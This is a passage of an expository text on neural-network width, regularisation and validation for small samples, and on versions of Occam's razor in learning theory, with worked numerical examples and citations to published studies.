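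*A Machine Learning Artificial Neural Network Calibration of the Strong-Line Oxygen Abundance* (Ho, 2019) varied the width of networks that estimate the oxygen content of glowing gas clouds in galaxies from 16 brightness ratios of their spectral lines. The networks had one hidden layer of 1 to 16 units, and the paper tested 50 strengths of the penalty on squared weights. The training sets had 191 to 765 clouds. For every combination, the results were averaged over 100 random splits into training and test data.

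With 191 clouds, the widest network was over-parameterised, with 289 weights, while a network with five units had 91. Many combinations of width and penalty did equally well on new clouds. A narrow layer with a weak penalty matched a wider layer with a stronger one, and a single fairly strong penalty prevented overfitting across a wide range of widths. One hidden unit was too few at every sample size, and its disadvantage grew with the amount of data. Adding a second hidden layer to a 16-unit network cut the typical training error from 0.15 to 0.12 (on a logarithmic scale) but left the test error unchanged.

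The penalty mattered in part because of the training method. Ho used a fast method that accounts for the curvature of the training error. Conjugate gradient does too, and it overfitted badly in Caruana and colleagues' experiment with 20 points. Gradient descent with small steps might have needed a smaller penalty.

The same pattern appears in one of Karakasis and Sidiropoulos' classification tests. When they stopped training at the best point on validation data, networks with 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 units had accuracies of 94.1%, 93.8% and 94.5%. When they trained until the networks overfitted, accuracy was about 91% to 92% without regularisation and about 95% with it. Accuracy differed by less than one point between widths, while regularisation raised it by about three.

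Wide layers sometimes fail on small samples in a less predictable way. *The Information Content of Krylov Observables* (2026), a physics study, used networks with 16 units and reports that repeating representative tasks with 128 units changed none of the main scores. But on one small subset of the data, a 128-unit network became unstable and gave a value of 0.17 for a quantity that theory requires to be zero. The study takes this as a reason to prefer small layers, though it is a single incident that a smaller step size or averaging several runs might have prevented. Without the theoretical value, the error could easily have gone unnoticed.

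### How many hidden features a sample can teach

A small sample limits how complicated a function anyone can learn from it, whatever the network. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, calculated this limit for data generated by a teacher network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit of the teacher responds to one direction in the input, called a feature. The features differ in importance, because the teacher's output weights v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on get smaller and smaller. With n noisy observations and d inputs, the best possible method can learn feature i only if

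(n/d) × vᵢ² / (σ² + ε) > a threshold

where σ² is the noise variance, ε is the remaining error of the best possible prediction, and the threshold depends only on the type of unit. The error ε counts as noise because, while one is trying to learn a single feature, everything still unknown about the others hides it. Below the threshold, the data reveal essentially nothing about the feature's direction. Above it, the estimate jumps to a good one, so features become learnable one at a time as data accumulate.

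Nguyen and Barbier call the number of learnable features the effective width. The error of the best method is then roughly a constant times

effective width × d/n

plus a contribution from the features that are still out of reach, which is the sum of their squared output weights. Each learnable feature adds about d/n because it has d weights to estimate. If vᵢ falls in proportion to 1/i, the effective width grows with the square root of n/d, and it takes four times as much data to learn twice as many features.

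As an invented example, suppose the squared output weights are 0.61/i², which add up to about 1, σ² + ε is 0.2, and the threshold is 5. With 300 points and ten inputs, n/d is 30, and a feature needs a squared output weight above 0.033, so only the first four qualify. With 1,200 points, eight do, or a few more because ε also shrinks.

A network for 300 points may still do better with more than four hidden units, because a wide layer can use many units for one feature. In Lawrence and colleagues' experiments, the best students were wider than the teacher. But when Nguyen and Barbier trained students of 10 to 100 units on noisy data from a teacher with 200 inputs and 100 hidden units, the test error rose beyond a critical width. In their clearest example, with 40,000 observations, a narrower student beat one with 100 units. They attribute this to the extra units fitting directions that the data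 cannot determine.

Even the widest student in that example had only about half as many weights as there were observations. The comparison covers only widths at which the traditional view also expects test error to rise, so we can't tell from it what would happen with 1,000 or 10,000 units. The students also trained for 10,000 passes through the data, with no restraint on their weights except rescaling each unit's input weights after every pass. Early stopping or a tuned penalty might have removed the rise. The theory assumes many normally distributed inputs and far more observations than inputs, and its derivation is not a full proof. For a few hundred points and ten inputs, it is a rough guide to how much detail to expect.

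### Choosing a network for 20 to 300 points

A wide hidden layer is a safe choice for data with little noise. Wider layers did as well or better in every experiment above that varied the width of a single hidden layer on clean curves or images. For noisy measurements, width matters less than whether something else restrains the fit. Ho found that most widths from 2 to 16 could do about equally well with a tuned weight penalty, but the widest layers with the weakest penalties predicted new clouds poorly. Without a penalty or early stopping, a narrow layer is therefore the safer choice for noisy data.

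Otherwise, it makes sense to fix the width first, then tune the penalty in steps of a factor of 3 or 10. For a curve with one input, 20 to 50 units is a reasonable start, since this is far more than most smooth curves need and still trains in seconds. The penalty needs tuning again after any large change in width.

Averaging networks is the easiest improvement because it needs no extra data. Averaging ten networks trained from different random starts removes 90% of the squared error that comes from differences between starts. Ho used the median prediction of 100 networks for the final model. When networks from different starts already agree closely, as they did on Zhao's noisy points, adding more will not help, but a stronger penalty might.

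The obvious way to choose the width is to keep the network with the lowest error on a validation set. With small samples, this is much less reliable than it seems. Take again the two networks from the first section, which lie at distances of 0.05 and 0.02 from the true curve when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. Their expected squared errors differ by only 0.0021. On a single validation point, the difference between their squared errors varies with a standard deviation of about

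2 × 0.2 × √(0.05² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.022

if the errors of the two networks are unrelated. The noise at that point multiplies the distance between the two curves, and this hides the small difference in quality. Averaging over 20 validation points reduces the standard deviation to 0.005, which is still more than twice the difference we want to detect. The better network then wins only about two times in three. To pick it 95% of the time would take about 290 validation points, as many as the whole data set or more.

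Trying many widths makes this worse. Suppose ten networks are each at a distance of 0.05 from the true curve, in unrelated ways. With 20 validation points, the one with the lowest validation error will on average look about 16% better than it really is. Since all ten are equally good, which width wins depends only on the choice of validation points. Holding back data also leaves less for training. In linear regression, training on 80 points instead of 100 raises the error due to noise by 25%.

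Cross-validation reduces both problems. One can divide the data into ten parts and test on each part a network trained on the other nine. With 100 points, this would pick the better of the two networks at best about five times in six. Repeating the procedure with new random divisions, as Ho did 100 times, averages out the effect of any particular division but not the noise in the measurements. After choosing the settings, one can train the final network on all the data.

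Even 20 validation points can rule out a bad choice, though. A network too stiff to follow the curve, at a distance of 0.2 from it, would have a higher validation error than the network at 0.02 about 96% of the time. So it is worth comparing a few very different widths, such as 2, 10 and 50 units, each with a few very different penalties. If the results for 10 and 50 are close, there is too little data to tell which is better, and averaging networks of both sizes is safer than picking the one with the lower error.

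## What has to be simple: the network, the class or the learned function

Occam's razor can favor either 10 or 50 hidden units, depending on what has to be simple. If the network should be simple, meaning that it has few weights, we should choose 10 units, which give 31 weights instead of 151. If the class of functions should be simple, meaning that it has low capacity, the number of units may not be enough to decide, because by Bartlett's theorem a wide layer with small weights can be less flexible than a narrow one with large weights. If the fitted curve should be simple, 50 units may be better, because a wider layer can often match the data with smaller weights.

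Dherin, Munn and Barrett (2021), in *The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning*, give an example showing that a network with many weights can learn a simple curve. They fitted 10 points with a network of three layers of 300 units, which has more than 90,000 weights, using stochastic gradient descent and no explicit regularisation. The final curve was close to the shortest path through the points. They measure the simplicity of a function of one input by the length of its curve. Between two points at height 0 that lie one unit apart, a straight line has length 1, while a line that rises to height 1 halfway and comes back has length 2.24. Their theory predicts that larger training steps favour flatter functions, and an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 followed this trend.

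Even the shortest curve through noisy points fits the noise, so it can predict worse than a curve that doesn't pass through them.

### One weight, unlimited capacity

Sterkenburg and colleagues use an example from Vapnik to show that the number of weights need not match capacity. The class contains the functions sin(ax), where a is the only adjustable number, and the sign of the function gives the label. Take the points x = 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, and choose any labels for them. The following value of a gives every point its label:

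a = π × (1 + sum of 10ⁱ over the points with a negative label)

where i is the position of the point in the list. If the labels of the first three points are plus, minus, plus, then a = 101π. The function values are sin(10.1π), sin(1.01π) and sin(0.101π), which are positive, negative and positive. The recipe works for any number of points, so the class has an infinite VC dimension.

The digits of the parameter *a* store the labels, so 100 labels can need a number with 100 digits. If *a* had to fit into 8 bits, the class would contain at most 256 functions and its VC dimension could not exceed 8. Conversely, replacing the slope of a straight line with the sum of 1,000 weights adds 999 parameters but leaves the class of functions unchanged.

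A class can also have low capacity when none of its members is simple. Suppose we write down ten highly irregular classifiers before seeing any data. By the Occam bound, 53 examples are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that any of the ten that fits them all has an error rate below 10%. The same guarantee for the 10-unit network takes 1,750 examples. Sterkenburg and colleagues quote the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who wrote in 1978 that the simplicity of the members is "only incidental" in such arguments.

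This is why the classical argument doesn't require the world to be simple. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, explains it as a matter of means and ends: anyone who wants to use the training error to estimate the test error reliably has to limit capacity or accept a penalty for it. Suppose the class is small enough that the two errors differ by at most 0.05 for every function in it. If the best training error is 0.30, no function in the class has a test error below 0.25, and we can try another class. We can therefore detect a bad choice of a small class. If a class can fit any labels, we can't tell from a training error of zero whether it was a bad choice.

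### Zhao's remark about backpropagation

Zhao writes that backpropagation "follows" Occam's razor by seeking the smallest possible network, and that a hidden layer with 10 to 100 times as many units as samples must overfit seriously. But backpropagation only computes the slopes of the training error for a network whose size someone has already chosen. The advice to keep networks small came from some of the algorithm's users, and others, such as Martin and Pittman, and Caruana and colleagues, disagreed. Dherin and colleagues used 90 hidden units per data point, which is within Zhao's range, and still got a smooth curve.

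Zhao also writes that support vector machines give up the razor because they minimize VC dimension instead of size. But if the razor applies to the class, minimizing VC dimension is a way of following it.

Zhao's method limits how sharply each unit can bend, which amounts to applying Occam's razor to the learned function. The limit can also be too strict, since the smoothest networks it produced on the sinc curve and the polynomial were smoother than the true functions.

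### A flexible class with a preference for simple functions

We can keep a large class and still favour its simpler members. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls such a preference a soft inductive bias and contrasts it with a hard restriction, which rules functions out entirely. Wilson's main example is a polynomial of high order with a penalty that grows with the power of x:

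loss = misfit to the data + sum over j of γʲ wⱼ²

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is greater than 1. The polynomial uses high powers only if they improve the fit by more than they add to the penalty.

Suppose the only data point is y = 1 at x = 1, so any coefficients that add up to 1 fit it exactly. With γ = 2, the exact fit with the smallest penalty has coefficients of about 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, and its prediction at x = 0.5 is 0.67 whether the order is 10 or 150. With γ = 1, which is ordinary weight decay, the coefficients are all equal, and the prediction at x = 0.5 is 0.18 at order 10 and 0.01 at order 150. So whether extra terms change the prediction depends on the penalty as well as on the number of terms.

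Wilson compared polynomials of order 2, order 15, and order 15 with the growing penalty on three regression problems, using training sets of different sizes. The penalised polynomial always did as well as or better than the other two. A polynomial of order 150 with such a penalty fitted both simple and complicated patterns reasonably, and could also fit pure noise perfectly. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels likewise had enough capacity to fit noise but made sensible predictions on structured data.

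The theory behind this view is a version of the Occam bound in which each function h has a prior probability P(h), fixed before seeing the data. With probability 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

test error rate ≤ training error rate + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

The size of the class no longer appears in the bound. One way to choose P is by file size. If a fixed compression scheme stores a trained network in C bits, ln(1/P) is at most about 0.69C + 2 ln C. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to 1,000 bits has a test error at most 0.08 above its training error. With 100 examples, the bound allows a gap of 0.39 even for a network that compresses to 30 bits. The bound is therefore nearly useless for choosing a width on small samples, but it shows that a guarantee is possible even when the class is huge.

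### Do random weights give simple functions?

Neural networks have no explicit penalty on complicated functions, so Wilson's account needs evidence that they are biased towards simple ones anyway. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, 2025) studied functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ functions. They measured a function's complexity K by how well a standard method can compress its string.

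Next they drew the weights of a network with ten layers of 40 tanh units at random, 100 million times, and recorded which function each draw produced. With weights of standard deviation 1, the probability of drawing a function of complexity K fell roughly as 2^(−K). The number of such functions grows as 2^K, so the two effects cancelled and the network produced simple and complicated functions about equally often.

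A weaker preference does not achieve this. If the probability fell only as 2^(−K/2), functions of complexity 100 would together be 2⁴⁵ times as likely as those of complexity 10. Something like this happened with weights of standard deviation 8. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but the network mostly produced complicated ones.

Mingard and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no training errors, and tested them on the other 64. For simple target functions, networks that started with the smaller weights predicted much better. For very complicated targets, both kinds did badly. Choosing at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than guessing.

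Mingard and colleagues compared a limit on the class of functions with a bias towards simple functions within it. They discarded every fit whose complexity exceeded a maximum, then raised the maximum. All the methods predicted best when the maximum equalled the complexity of the target. Above that point, the error of random choice grew in proportion to the maximum, while the error of the network with the smaller weights hardly changed. Making complicated functions available does little harm when a method is strongly biased towards simple ones.

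An earlier version of the work, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), found a similar pattern on 1,000 handwritten digits. Networks that started with larger weights predicted worse, and the difference shrank when a quarter or half of the labels were wrong.

These experiments support the general account better than any claim about width, because they varied the scale of the starting weights and the number of layers but not the number of units per layer. Neal's results on infinitely wide networks suggest that, with suitably scaled weights, the preference would approach a limit as the layer widens. Random weights also cannot be the whole explanation, since gradient descent clearly beat typical random fits in Pakman and colleagues' experiments.

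### The Occam factor

Bayesian statistics has its own version of the razor, which the physicist David MacKay brought to neural networks in the early 1990s. It compares models by their evidence, the probability that a model gives to the observed data after averaging over its prior. For classifiers that must fit every label, the evidence is the chance that weights drawn at random from the prior fit them all.

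Suppose that we wonder whether to add one weight to a model, and that the data alone would put its value at â, with a standard error of e. If the weight has a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation s, then

evidence with the weight / evidence without it = e/√(s² + e²) × exp( (â²/2) × (1/e² − 1/(s² + e²)) )

The exponential measures how much the extra weight improves the fit. The factor before it, called the Occam factor, is the weight's uncertainty after seeing the data divided by its uncertainty before. With e = 0.1 and s = 1, the Occam factor is about 0.1. If â = 0.15, the exponential is 3.0, so the ratio is 0.3, which favors the smaller model. The ratio favors the larger model only if â is more than about 0.22 from zero.

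The penalty depends on the prior. If ten extra weights each have s = 1 and the data put them all at zero, they reduce the evidence by a factor of about 10 billion. But if s is 1/2 for the first extra weight, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third and so on, even an unlimited number of them reduces the evidence by a factor of only 28, because the prior already holds the later weights close to zero.

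Wilson describes a 2000 result by Carl Rasmussen and Zoubin Ghahramani that makes this point. They used a prior of this kind on models built from sine and cosine waves, and the evidence favoured models with many waves. Wilson contrasts this with a well-known textbook example in which the evidence is highest for a polynomial of intermediate order, and attributes that result to a prior that treats all the coefficients alike. Neal's scaling has a similar effect in a hidden layer. The prior on each output weight narrows as the layer widens, so the evidence levels off and the Bayesian razor gives no reason to prefer a narrow layer.

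### Counting effective parameters

Another way to defend the traditional curve is to change what we plot on its horizontal axis. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, examined methods whose prediction at an input x is a weighted sum of the training values:

f(x) = s₁(x) y₁ + s₂(x) y₂ + … + sₙ(x) yₙ

They define the effective number of parameters as n times the average of s₁² + … + sₙ² over a chosen set of inputs. Averaging the k nearest points gives n/k effective parameters. Ordinary least squares, measured at the training inputs, gives as many as the model has weights. A method that ignores the data has none, however complicated its fixed curve, because the measure depends on how strongly the predictions respond to individual observations, not on the shape of the function.

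The choice of inputs matters because an exact fit always uses n effective parameters at the n training inputs, where it repeats the training values, but may use far more or fewer between them. Joining 100 points with straight lines uses 100 effective parameters at the points and an average of about 67 between them. The order-20 polynomial through 21 points uses more than 30 million halfway between the first two points.

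If the noise variance is σ², the variance of a prediction is σ² times the sum of its squared weights. So we can find the effective number of parameters for minimum-norm regression from the variance formulas of Hastie and colleagues. With 100 training points and independent inputs, it is:

| Weights in the model | Effective parameters at training inputs | Effective parameters at new inputs |
|---|---|---|
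| 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 90 | 90 | 900 |
| 110 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 11 |

By this measure, the model with 1,000 weights is the simplest one in the table.

Curth and colleagues reanalysed three of the double-descent curves that Belkin and colleagues had published, for decision trees, boosting (which adds up many small trees) and regression on random features. In each, the way of adding parameters changed partway along the axis. For decision trees, parameters were added first by giving a single tree more leaves and then by averaging more trees. In the regression, once there are more features than the n training examples, the minimum-norm fit uses n combinations of the features, and further features only improve those combinations. By changing where the switch happened, Curth and colleagues could move the peak, remove it or produce several. When they plotted test error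 against the effective number of parameters, measured at new inputs, all three curves became U-shaped.

A U-shape is not guaranteed, though, because the measure reflects only variance. In the linear model above, the versions with 50 and 200 weights both have 100 effective parameters at new inputs. With a noise variance of 0.2, their errors are 0.20 and 0.70, because the larger model also has bias.

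Curth and colleagues deliberately left out neural networks, but the same three researchers filled part of that gap a year later. In *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) approximated each training step as a linear change and added up the steps. This expresses a trained network's prediction as a weighted sum of the training labels plus a term from the starting weights. The approximation was very close when the steps were small, but it requires the network's gradients for every training and test example at every step, which takes too much computation for very large networks.

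They then trained networks with one hidden layer of increasing width to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 photographs. The test error showed a double descent. The effective number of parameters at the training inputs kept rising with width, but at the test inputs it fell once the networks passed the interpolation threshold. This is good evidence that, on new inputs, a wider layer can depend less on individual labels than a narrower one. The count is available only after training, so it can't be used to choose the width in advance.

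### A theorem for classes but not for single functions

Wilson, Mingard and Dherin all apply Occam's razor to the function that training produces rather than to the class. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the razor then loses its justification. For classes, theorems connect low capacity to a small gap between training and test error, whatever the source of the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for a single function. Anyone who says that a wide network predicts well because it finds a simple exact fit still has to explain why simple fits should predict well. In their view, the word "simple" makes the assumption that such fits predict well look like an established principle.

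The simplicity of a single function depends on how we describe it. The function y = log x is a curve if the network receives x as its input and a straight line if it receives log x. Two people who fit the same ten measurements with the same preference for straight lines will get different predictions between the points if one of them takes the logarithm of x first. So "choose the simplest function" is not definite advice until someone has chosen the inputs and the measure of simplicity, and that choice is an assumption about the problem.

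Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several replies. One is that the world is simple, as the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes for the laws of physics, but they find this too strong an assumption to explain why networks succeed. Another is that the way people collect and organise data produces simple patterns. They give more weight to the suggestion that a preference for simplicity suits only some kinds of data. Robert Batterman and James Woodward, for instance, explain success on photographs by statistical regularities shared by photographs, and Damien Teney and colleagues argue that the simplicity preference of rectified linear units suits images but not tables. That would fit Olson and colleagues' finding that random forests usually beat large networks on tables.

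A preference for simple functions can also lead a network to learn the wrong pattern. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models training as a search for the shortest description of the data, counting the bits that describe a rule plus the bits that correct its mistakes. Suppose a 50-bit rule predicts a digit's label from its colour and needs 0.30 bits per example for corrections, while a 200-bit rule predicts it from the digit's shape and needs 0.05. The colour rule gives the shorter description up to 600 examples, and the shape rule does beyond that. In the paper's experiments with coloured digits, networks changed the features they relied on in the order the theory predicts. A network that relies on colour does well on new data from the same source but fails when the colours change.

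The best candidate for the missing theorem is a compression bound like Wilson's, which applies to the individual function. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the bound is tight only when some function that fits the data is compressible under the chosen prior, which is again an assumption about the problem. This is true, but the classical theorems have the same limitation. They show that a good fit by a function from a small class is unlikely to be luck, but they don't guarantee that the class contains such a function. A compression bound likewise shows that a good fit is unlikely to be luck when the function has a short description, which anyone can check from the file size after training.

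The objection is much stronger for noisy data. If 10% of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong at random, a network that fits every label has to encode which ones are wrong, which takes at least 0.47 bits per label on average. Even the sharper form of the bound for exact fits, (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/n, then limits the error rate only to some value above 0.32, however many examples there are. Copying the label of the nearest training point can have an error rate as low as 0.18 on the same data. Compression bounds can therefore help explain why a large network does well when it fits clean labels or ignores the wrong ones, but they cannot explain why an exact fit to noisy labels is sometimes harmless.

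There is also a guarantee for a single function that requires no notion of simplicity. If 100 labelled examples were not used to train or choose the network, its error rate on them is within 0.14 of its true error rate with 95% confidence, whether it has 10 hidden units or 10,000. This can show that a particular wide network predicts well, but it doesn't explain why training found a good function among all those that fit.
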